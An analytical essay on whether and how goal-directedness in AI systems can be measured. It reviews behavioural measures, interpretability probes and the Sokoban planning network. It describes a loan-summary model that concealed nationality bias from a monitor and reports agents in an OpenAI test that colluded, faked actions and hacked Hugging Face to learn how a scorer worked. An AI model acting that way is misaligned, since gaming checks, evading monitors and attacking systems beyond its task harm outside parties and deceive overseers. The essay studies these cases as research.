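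A mouse that chooses its side by tossing a coin scores zero. So does any system measured against a goal that its actions cannot affect, such as sunny weather. We can predict every move of a mouse that always turns left, but it scores zero for the goal of finding cheese, because it finds the cheese only half the time. It scores the full 1 bit for the goal of being on the left.

This last result shows a problem with the measure. Any system that behaves without randomness gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues point out that measuring how far a language model is directed towards the text it writes would therefore tell us little. The investigator has to choose outcomes that are separate from the system's actions, and if she leaves out the outcome the system is pursuing, the score will be misleadingly low.

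### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their objections are variations on the mouse:

- There is no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a way to get it as any other.
- A stone takes the place of the mouse. It cannot move, so its best behaviour is the same as its random behaviour.
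- A black hole takes the place of the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

In each case, they say, we can't distinguish pursuing the goal from behaving at random, so the definition seems to count anything as goal-directed.

MEG already handles these cases by giving all three a score of zero. Where there is no cheese, nothing the mouse does changes its chance of getting any, so assuming that it wants cheese predicts its behaviour no better than a coin toss. The same is true of the black hole. The stone can do only one thing, so even random guessing predicts it perfectly and no goal can improve on that. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the rule about goals a system cannot affect may deal with the stone, but they think the black hole case depends on how we model the situation. They are partly right. If the hole were closer on the left and we assumed that the mouse wanted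 to reach it quickly, the mouse's choice would matter and the score could rise above zero, but that is a different goal from simply wanting to reach the hole.

They also correctly point out that no behaviour can score above zero when the maze has no cheese, so a score of zero doesn't show that the mouse has no interest in cheese. MacDermott and colleagues themselves say that a lack of evidence for a goal does not necessarily mean the goal is absent. To learn more, we would have to test the mouse in a maze with cheese.

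### How finely to specify a goal

MEG does not resolve Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about how finely to specify a goal. A mouse seeking cheese may want this particular piece or any piece, and it may want to eat the cheese now, claim it for later, or only stop being hungry. An experimenter can test some of these possibilities, for example by swapping the cheese for another piece, but she can always divide the goal more finely than her tests can distinguish.

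According to a theorem in MacDermott and colleagues' paper, if the mouse's choice affects its hunger only through whether it gets the cheese, its score for getting the cheese must be at least as high as its score for relieving its hunger. The measure therefore can't show that the mouse wants the cheese only as a means to relieving its hunger. The theorem is still useful in practice, because it implies that if a system is aiming at something next week, we should be able to find evidence of that aim in what it brings about tomorrow.

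The same difficulty came up in one of their experiments, which used a simulated grid with a cliff and a gusty wind. They calculated the best policy for reaching any square in a goal region, then repeated this with larger regions. As the region grew, the policy's score for that goal fell, because a larger region is easier to reach by accident. They also had a program search for the goal that best fitted the policy, and the score for that goal stayed high. The policy always headed for the nearest squares in the region, so a goal that included only those squares fitted it better. The best-fitting goal was therefore narrower than the one used to calculate the policy.

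Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score for goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system. That is a fair description of MEG, but the answer doesn't depend only on which goals the investigator chooses to compare. It also depends on how the system behaves, such as whether the mouse goes after a new piece of cheese.

### The coin and the end of the level

In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues described an AI system whose behaviour in training had fitted two goals equally well. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for successful behaviour, to train agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it and carried on to the end.

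In training, an agent that reached the end of a level also got the coin, so "it wants the coin" and "it wants to reach the end" predicted the same behaviour. Any score based on that behaviour would have been the same for both. Ockham's razor would not have helped either, since the two descriptions are about equally short. Inferring the goal from the reward would have given the coin, which was the wrong answer, because the researchers had meant to reward getting it.

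Moving the coin separated the two goals, just as changing the ice separated the mouse's goal from its habit in Kenton and colleagues' example. The agents still jumped over the obstacles, so they had not lost their skill at the game. But the result does not identify a single goal, because the agents' behaviour fits both running to the end of the level and running right until a wall blocks them. We would need a level that ends on the left to tell these apart. Someone predicting what an agent will do needs to choose between them for such a level, but not for ordinary levels.

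MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in MEG, which measures how well a goal predicts behaviour in the situations the system meets. They suggest that a true goal might still predict behaviour when those situations change, whereas a spurious one might not.

### How fully language models use their abilities

With a language model, a researcher can simply state a goal in the instructions and see how well the model pursues it. A poor result is ambiguous, however, because the model may have lacked the ability or may not have used it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by measuring

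(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance).

Suppose a model has to build a tall tower from two blocks. Picking blocks at random gives an average height of 15 cm. The model could average 17 cm if it made full use of its ability to measure blocks, but its towers average 16.5 cm. It gains 1.5 cm over random picking out of a possible 2 cm, so it scores 0.75. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1 if it does as well as its ability allows.

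To find out what each model could do, Everitt and colleagues first tested it on the separate parts of a task, such as estimating one block's height. They then used simulations to work out how well it would do on the whole task if it performed each part equally well there. The tasks took place in a text-based world with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading was typically off by about 10 per cent. There were four main tasks:

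- **Information gathering:** measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them.
- **Cognitive effort:** given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers that are as equal as possible.
- **Plan and execute:** choose two such towers and build them, although one action in five turns into a random one and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt.
- **Combined:** do the same without knowing the heights in advance.

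The experiments, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each model attempted every task 30 times with each number of blocks. No model clearly made full use of its abilities on the information-gathering and combined tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and the results are uncertain enough that these two may have done so.

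The models fell short mostly because they took too few measurements. Every model took fewer readings of each block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and got three readings above 10 cm, which is taller than any block could be. It wrote that it should probably measure each block several times but would proceed for now, and then it built a poor tower.

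The scores differed from ordinary performance. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very highly because they built towers as well during it as when building was the only task. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect when building was the only task but did no better than the others on the plan-and-execute task, so they scored lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Apart from the Gemini models, they also ranked similarly in a further test of whether a model would rebuild a fallen tower.

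Everitt and colleagues also found that telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, while telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it performed well below what its abilities allowed.

These results show that the models often did not use abilities they had, but the reason is less clear. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short or to finish promptly. A model that takes only one reading may therefore be weakly directed at building towers or strongly directed at finishing. The score measures only how fully a model pursues the goal in its instructions, so it can't distinguish these two explanations.

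Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that this method could in theory handle the stone and the black hole, because it accounts for what a system is able to do. But in both cases the best possible performance equals random performance, so the formula divides zero by zero and gives no score.

Newer models have replaced all eight, and the experiment left out "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, because they often made up the environment's responses. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a later experiment in which a language-model agent had to find its way across a simulated grid. The researchers tested the agent's abilities, then compared its routes with the best possible ones. It did worse on more difficult grids, but changes that didn't affect a grid's difficulty made little difference. It also coped when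 it had to reach one goal on the way to another. However, irrelevant things that looked like goals affected its behaviour. The results are some evidence that the agent was pursuing its assigned goal and not following a fixed route, but they come from one agent in a simple setting.

### Why language models are harder to read than animals

Inferring a model's goal is harder when we can't assume that it is the one in its instructions. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, encountered this problem while studying strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve a goal. Researchers testing a deception detector need examples they know are deceptive. To label an example, they have to say what the model believed and was trying to do.

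We can often work out an agent's beliefs, desires or actions if we know the other two. We can usually make a good guess at an animal's desires, since most of what animals do serves feeding, fleeing, fighting or mating. If a hungry dog digs under one bush and ignores the others, it probably believes there is food there. We have no comparable list for language models, so we have to infer both the belief and the desire from the action. One could say that a model wants to do well by the standard its developers used in training. Smith and colleagues compare this to saying that an animal wants to maximise its genetic fitness. Fitness may explain how the animal came to behave as it does, but the animal doesn't think about it.

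A language model's beliefs are also less stable than an animal's. A few sentences in its instructions can change what it treats as true or lead it to play a part. Suppose a researcher tells a model that it is selling a car with faulty brakes, and it assures the customer that the brakes are fine. It may be trying to mislead the customer, or it may be writing the lines of a dishonest salesman. With a chatbot we also can't compare words with deeds, because its statements are its only actions. If a man says that a box is empty and then reaches into it for his keys, his action shows that he thinks they are there, but when a chatbot contradicts itself, we have only its conflicting statements to go on.

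Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model began to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which the monitor did not penalise. The model may have planned to conceal its reasons, or training may have given it a habit of criticising these applicants. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely in such a narrow setting, but would want to investigate further.

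They see some hope of solving the problem, because researchers can change a model's instructions far more easily than they can change a dog's circumstances, then see whether the model's behaviour depends on what it seems to believe about its audience. They accept that some uncertainty may remain. A man who says he left his keycard at home may have no definite belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket, and some of a model's beliefs may be just as indefinite. They are more hopeful about studying agents that do complicated work, because such agents act as well as talk.

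### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks with an automatic scorer. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI at first reported that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the tasks.

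In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded instead that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked, and that stealing answers was less important to them. They spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, an independent research organisation, and published their findings on 26 August. OpenAI released its own 37-page account the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

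The agents could have attacked Hugging Face to get answers to their tasks or to get past a check on how they had obtained them. Either motive could have led to the same attack, so the best evidence is what the agents already had and what they believed. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to solve in the required way, an unintended flaw in ExploitGym. The agents had found a way to communicate with one another, and well before the attack they had worked out how to produce the answers that would count as proof of success. But they believed that the scorer would also read the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained its answer improperly. They therefore had no reason to attack Hugging Face for the answers alone, but they did have one if they wanted to get past this check, because they hoped to find records there showing how the scorer worked.

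As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had not set up the check, and the agents could have passed with the answers they had. The explanation therefore has to include the agents' false belief. Someone who assumed that the agents knew how the scoring worked would have struggled to explain why they kept looking.

The investigators had over 70,000 messages and files exchanged by about 1,200 agents, and around 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. These showed that the attack grew out of earlier joint projects to fool the scorer. Many agents looked for ways to alter the record of their actions but showed no interest in disguising their reasoning, which makes the reasoning somewhat better evidence of what they were trying to do. Smith and colleagues also think written reasoning is a sound guide to deception in current models, though it may not remain one. Interest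 in Hugging Face fell when the attack produced nothing useful about the scorer, but this is weaker evidence because many agents' runs ended at about the same time.

The roughly 700 agents that took part may not all have shared the group's motive. Wijk and colleagues report that agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but joined because they thought the research would be useful to everyone and because they tended to help their peers. Some were also carrying out assignments from other agents, and one researcher observed that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. An agent might therefore have joined to do its share of the work, regardless of what the work was for.

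Rajcic and Søgaard use an example of two mice to argue that when each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, calculating how goal-directed either one is soon becomes impractical. The investigators didn't attempt such a calculation for 1,200 agents.

The investigators couldn't read all the messages and transcripts, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. This was awkward because about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were instances of the same model. They found that it made mistakes and often accepted an agent's own view of what the agent was doing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained actions that agents had faked, although the cases the investigators found looked like small tests. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, but the investigators say that, except where they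 note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

They write cautiously that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by an interest in the scorer. The inference about the group seems fairly strong, since it depends mostly on what the agents already had and what they repeatedly told one another. The claims about why individual agents joined are less certain because they depend more on GPT-5.6 Sol's reading of long transcripts.

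If the agents wanted to understand the scorer, they would probably have left Hugging Face alone if someone had told them how the scorer worked. We would predict the same if their goal was broader, such as passing any test by any means they could find. The two goals lead to different predictions about a test with no hidden scorer but some other obstacle to passing. The investigation did not cover how the agents would behave in other circumstances, or how their training had led to the attack.

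## Looking for goals inside an AI system

The CoinRun agents' behaviour in training did not show whether they were pursuing the coin or the end of the level. Researchers trying to settle such a question can also look inside the system. They can read every number in a neural network, change any of them and run the network again, which they cannot do with a dog's brain.

If researchers find that a network represents a target, works out a route to it and follows that route, this would support the claim that reaching the target is its goal. If they find only a rule for running right until a wall blocks the way, they will have to correct the claim, because it holds only in familiar levels. Finding nothing that corresponds to the goal wouldn't make the claim false. Dennett's chess program could still be correctly described as wanting to get its queen out early, even though it contained no rule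 about the queen.

### "Just" multiplying matrices

Some people think we don't need to look for goals inside a language model. They say it has none because it only multiplies matrices, or only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word).

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses the vision scientist David Marr's three levels of description. The top level describes what a system computes and why, the middle level its representations and steps, and the bottom level how the hardware carries out those steps. Matrix multiplication belongs to the bottom level. Researchers know nearly everything about a network at that level, but they still can't say how it solves most problems. A network that plays chess well and one that moves at random both multiply matrices, so we can't tell from the multiplication whether either has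 a goal.

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) answers the objection by comparing AI systems with people. Neurons and chemical signals produce everything a voter does, but it is still true that she went to the polling station to vote for her party. The comparison shows that the objection is a bad argument, but not that any particular language model has goals.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish a language model, which gives a probability for each possible next token, from a system that contains one, and write that "only systems behave". The system picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Some of the tokens may be commands that other programs carry out. An agent books a flight by producing tokens, just as a person books one by moving her fingers.

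List cites Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who argue that a model could acquire beliefs in training because an accurate picture of the world helps it predict text. For example, a model that has to continue the record of a chess game would do better if it kept track of the board and worked out which moves lead to a win. Whether a given model does this is an empirical question. Even if it does, winning may be the goal of the player it is predicting rather than its own, just as the wish to humour a nephew belonged to Aunt Bertha and not to Block's machine.

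### A map inside a language model

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* examines both the behaviour and the internal workings of an agent. The agent ran on GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI whose weights anyone can download. It read a text version of a square grid with walls, reasoned in writing, and then moved one cell up, down, left or right towards a goal cell. The grids were 7 to 15 cells wide.

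The researchers recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes between its input and its output, just before it began to reason and again just before it chose a move. They then trained probes, small classifiers that extract information from a network's activations. Given the activations and a cell's coordinates, a probe predicted whether the cell contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor.

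On 11-by-11 grids, the better probe labelled about 76 per cent of cells correctly, compared with 39 per cent for a linear probe, which can only compute a weighted sum of the activations. The better probe's map missed many walls and often marked several neighbouring cells as the agent or the goal. But its best estimate for each was on average less than two steps from the true position, even on the largest grids.

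The researchers used another probe to read the agent's next ten moves all at once. Before the model reasoned, the best version got the next move right 41.5 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. It got all of the next five moves right 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing. After the model reasoned, the probe's accuracy on the next move rose to 66.5 per cent, but its accuracy on sequences of five or more moves fell. The map's accuracy also fell, from about 75 per cent of cells to 60. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the model from representing the layout to choosing its next move. Another possibility is that the layout survived in a form the probe couldn't read.

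The decoded map gives a new way to interpret the agent's mistakes. A wrong move may mean that the agent isn't pursuing the goal, or that it is pursuing the goal but is mistaken about where things are. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map, which is some evidence that the agent was heading for the goal even when its behaviour suggested otherwise.

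I would not put much weight on that figure alone. On open floor, two of the four moves usually lead towards the goal, so some of these matches would occur by chance. Overall, the agent's moves also fitted the real grid better than the decoded map, by about 87 per cent to 82.5 per cent. If the decoded map steered the agent, we would expect the opposite. The researchers attribute this result to having reduced a blurred map to one cell for the agent and one for the goal. When they allowed several candidate cells for each, the decoded maps fitted the moves better than the real grid did, but allowing more candidates also makes it easier to find a fit.

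### Changing the plan

A probe shows that information is present in a system, but not that the system uses it, just as a man's shadow shows his movements without causing them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for saying that a pattern of activations represents something. The pattern must carry information about that thing, the network must use the information, and it must be possible to make the network get the thing wrong by altering the pattern.

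In the grid experiment, the researchers replaced activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's choice of move only when they did it in every layer at once, and only at the tokens that described the grid or at the token just before the move. Replacing activations in a single layer at the tokens where the probes had read the map had no effect. The map the probes read there may have accompanied the model's choice without causing it, and the researchers say that the causal link remains to be established.

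In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) had more success with a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Nobody gave the network a model of the game or a procedure for searching through moves. Its memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers.

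Bush and colleagues trained one set of probes to read, for each square, the direction, if any, in which the network would next push a box off that square. Another set read the direction from which the player would next step onto the square. Probes given only the board did far worse, so the first two sets were not simply working from the board layout. When the researchers drew the results as arrows, the arrows usually formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends, and the network sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. The arrows became more accurate when the researchers made the player stand still for the first five steps.

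The researchers then altered the network's plan. They built levels with a short and a long route to the same result, where the network normally took the short one. Each probe had learned a set of 32 numbers that stood for "never". The researchers added these numbers to the network's memory at squares on the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the numbers for the direction that led along it.

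In the last layer, this made the player take the long route in 98.8 per cent of trials, against 27.8 per cent when random numbers of a similar size were added. In levels where the choice was between routes for a box, it worked in 80.6 per cent, against 4.1 per cent for random numbers. The random numbers served as a control, because any large enough disturbance might have changed the route. The results for boxes were weaker in the first layer, at 56.2 per cent against 31.5 per cent for random numbers.

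The arrows therefore pass Woodward's test for a cause, because changing them changes the network's moves. A trial counted as a success only if the network still solved the level, so in each successful trial it reached the same end by different means. This is Nagel's plasticity, except that the researchers changed the route inside the network rather than on the board.

The experiment doesn't locate the goal, however. Bush and colleagues did not find a state that meant "boxes belong on targets" and change it so that the network put the boxes elsewhere. We infer the goal from where the routes lead. The map in the language model doesn't reveal a goal either, because representing where something is differs from trying to get there. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that believing a house is on fire is not the same as intending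 to set it on fire, although both involve representing a burning house.

### When the mechanism might correct the goal

Looking inside a system could also show that we have described its goal wrongly. In some grids, the researchers placed a key that opened nothing. The language model's agent picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of the agent's unhelpful moves were towards the key. When one of two equally short routes passed a useless key, the agent picked it up 67 per cent of the time. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games.

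The agent may have a second, weaker goal of collecting keys, or an old habit may interfere with its only goal. The experiment with keys tested only behaviour, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right. If researchers could alter how the model represents the key and the detours stopped, they would know that this representation caused the detours. To find out whether collecting keys is a goal, they would also have to check whether the model plans routes to keys.

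The same approach could help with the CoinRun agents. Suppose researchers altered an agent's representation of the coin and its route stayed the same, but altering its representation of the end wall changed the route. They would then have reason to doubt that the agent was pursuing the coin, without moving the coin itself. This would be useful if a situation that would distinguish two possible goals were rare or too dangerous to create.

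### A thousand small networks

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that we can find goals by looking inside networks. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. Each task was to separate two clouds of points, but the clouds differed between the tasks. They then used linear and non-linear classifiers to predict from each network's weights which task it had learned. Once there were enough networks for a fair test, neither kind of classifier did better than chance. They conclude that goals are "not directly encoded".

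The information must be somewhere in the weights, though, because the weights determine what a network does. Someone could probably identify a network's task by running it on points from both tasks. The test shows that these classifiers couldn't identify the task from a list of weights. This may be partly because networks with very different lists of weights can do the same thing. For instance, if a network has ten units in its middle layer, we can put them in any of about 3.6 million orders without changing its outputs. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the failure may be due to the kind of classifier they used, although they think there is a deeper reason.

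The test differs from the other two experiments in that it read weights from many networks, while the probes for the language model and the Sokoban network each read activations from a single network as it worked. Rajcic and Søgaard were criticising Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera's proposal to detect goal-directedness with a classifier, but by their own account that classifier also reads activations. And separating points is a goal only in a weak sense, since the networks take no actions and have no disturbances to overcome. The result is a reason to doubt that one detector could read the goal of any network from its weights, but it doesn't count against the arrows in the Sokoban network.

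### Goals that a network may not contain

Rajcic and Søgaard have two more general arguments. One is that different mechanisms can realise the same goal, so what we learn about cheese-seeking in one mouse may not help us recognise it in another. This is a good reason to expect that researchers will need new probes for each network, but not to deny that both mice seek cheese. An explanation by goal is most useful when it covers many mechanisms, as with the lizard that keeps warm in several ways.

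The other argument is that the environment partly determines what a goal is. Suppose a mouse learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. A complete description of its brain might mention yellow and not cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard say that the mouse may still be directed at cheese, just as an astronaut on her way to the Evening Star is on her way to Venus, whether or not she knows they are the same. If the mouse runs to a lemon in the maze, "something yellow" predicts its behavior better than "cheese" does, but "cheese" may still better explain why it learned to search at all.

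They also cite a study of mice whose brain cells tracked the animal's progress through a task. They take this to mean that an animal can reach a goal without representing the goal itself. The Sokoban network may be similar, since its arrows represent steps and nobody has found a separate representation of the finished puzzle.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from these arguments, and from their objections to behavioural measures, that goal-directedness has no objective measure. They argue that any measurement depends on the description a researcher has chosen. They don't think such measurements are useless, but they want researchers to state their assumptions and to study how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations.

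Researchers do choose what to look for. Bush and colleagues chose the two kinds of arrow before they trained a probe, but they didn't choose the result. The altered arrows might have had no effect, as happened when the grid researchers changed a single layer. There can be a fact about whether a particular state steers a particular system even though there is no single scale for goal-directedness.

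### Training as selection

If a network's present workings don't determine its goal, perhaps its history does. Natural selection gives the heart its function, and training resembles selection. The usual training method makes many small changes to a network's weights, each in a direction that improves its score, so the network ends up with parts that helped it score well.

Cummins's objection that natural selection can't explain why an individual has an organ doesn't apply to training, because training changes the individual network. A part's earlier effect on the training score can therefore help explain why this network has that part now.

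There is a little evidence of this kind for the Sokoban network. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of it after every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The more accurately they could read plans from a copy, the more that copy tended to gain from extra time before moving. We would expect this correlation if training strengthened the plans because they helped, but it doesn't establish that this happened.

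The CoinRun agents show the limits of the idea. Only the coin brought a reward, so an agent that got it without reaching the end of the level would have scored just as well. The function of what the agents learned is therefore to get the coin, by the same reasoning Millikan used to exclude the heart's thumping. On this account, the agents' history explains why running past the coin is a malfunction, but we can't predict from it that an agent will do so.

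Training history can give a network's parts a function, as evolution does for organs. But to find out what the network is steering towards now, we need to test its behaviour or its mechanism. If randomly generated weights happened to match a trained agent's, a network with those weights would have no training history, yet it would run past the coin in exactly the same way.

Training history might also help determine what an internal state represents. Williams and colleagues list training examples as a possible factor, along with a state's inputs, its effects on behaviour and its relations to other states. Researchers could agree about every number in the network and still disagree about what a state represents. For example, if training examples count, a state that responds to the end wall might represent the coin and misrepresent it whenever the coin is elsewhere, but if only present inputs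 count, the same state correctly represents the wall.

### Which mechanistic explanation to accept

Researchers can also disagree about the mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network's internal steps provide a single ideal explanation of its behaviour, which researchers should try to recover. On their view, an explanation that predicts the right outputs but describes the wrong steps is inadequate. For example, a description of the noughts-and-crosses program that searches would predict the moves of the program that uses a table, but it would get the second program's steps wrong.

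Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one correct division into parts. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is the true one, and researchers may likewise need one division to control a network and another to understand how it handles new cases. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also think that the best explanation for a given person depends on what she already understands and wants to do. The two groups mainly disagree about whether all these explanations have the same target.

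Allowing several levels doesn't resolve every conflict. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe a case in which two groups of researchers proposed mechanisms for the same network that could not both be right. To choose between such explanations, they recommend asking how accurate and how simple each is, how well it connects separate observations, and whether it is hard to vary. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would raise

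log(probability of the data, given the explanation) − complexity of the explanation.

If we measure both terms in bits, this score is the description length with its sign reversed. Suppose an explanation takes 100 bits to state and gives the data a probability of 2^−40, so its score is −140. Adding a special case that takes 10 bits and raises the probability to 2^−35 would lower the score to −145, so the explanation is better without it. The economy criterion therefore applies to choosing between mechanisms as well as between a mechanism and a goal, and it raises the same difficulties in both cases. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that different measures of simplicity can rank explanations differently.

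They exclude explanations by purpose from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work internally. But they use Marr's top level of analysis, which specifies the goal of a computation. Williams and colleagues also stress that the search for a mechanism usually begins with a behaviour that needs explaining. Bush and colleagues knew which arrows to look for because they knew what a player has to do to solve the puzzle.

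### Real agents and as-if agents

A critic might accept all this evidence and still say that AI systems only behave as if they had goals. List's reply builds on Dennett's intentional stance. Dennett sometimes wrote that anything we can usefully predict by treating it as an agent is an agent by definition. List thinks this makes agency depend too much on the observer. In his view, if treating a system as an agent helps explain its behavior, that is evidence that it really is an agent, just as the success of explanations that cite gravity is evidence that gravity exists.

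List, whose main interest is free will, says a system has it if it acts on states such as beliefs and desires, can choose between alternatives, and controls its actions, meaning that those states make the difference to what it does. He leaves open whether any current AI system meets these conditions, but he excludes the chess computer and the thermostat because we can explain both perfectly well without treating them as agents. He thinks that if an AI system were so complex that the only practicable way to explain it was as an agent, we would have the same reason to call it one as we have with people.

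Treating usefulness as evidence is better than treating it as a definition because it allows us to be wrong, as we would be about Block's machine if we judged it only by its conversation. But the comparison with gravity is imperfect. We can't correctly predict how stones fall without including gravity, but we could predict a network's outputs exactly from a complete description of its computation, without mentioning goals.

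Because List emphasizes what is practicable, the evidence also depends on how much we know. Before anyone looked inside the Sokoban network, treating it as a planner was one of the few ways to explain its play. Bush and colleagues made the network easier to explain mechanistically, so by List's standard the case for calling it an agent should have weakened. Instead it became stronger, because they found a plan in the mechanism.
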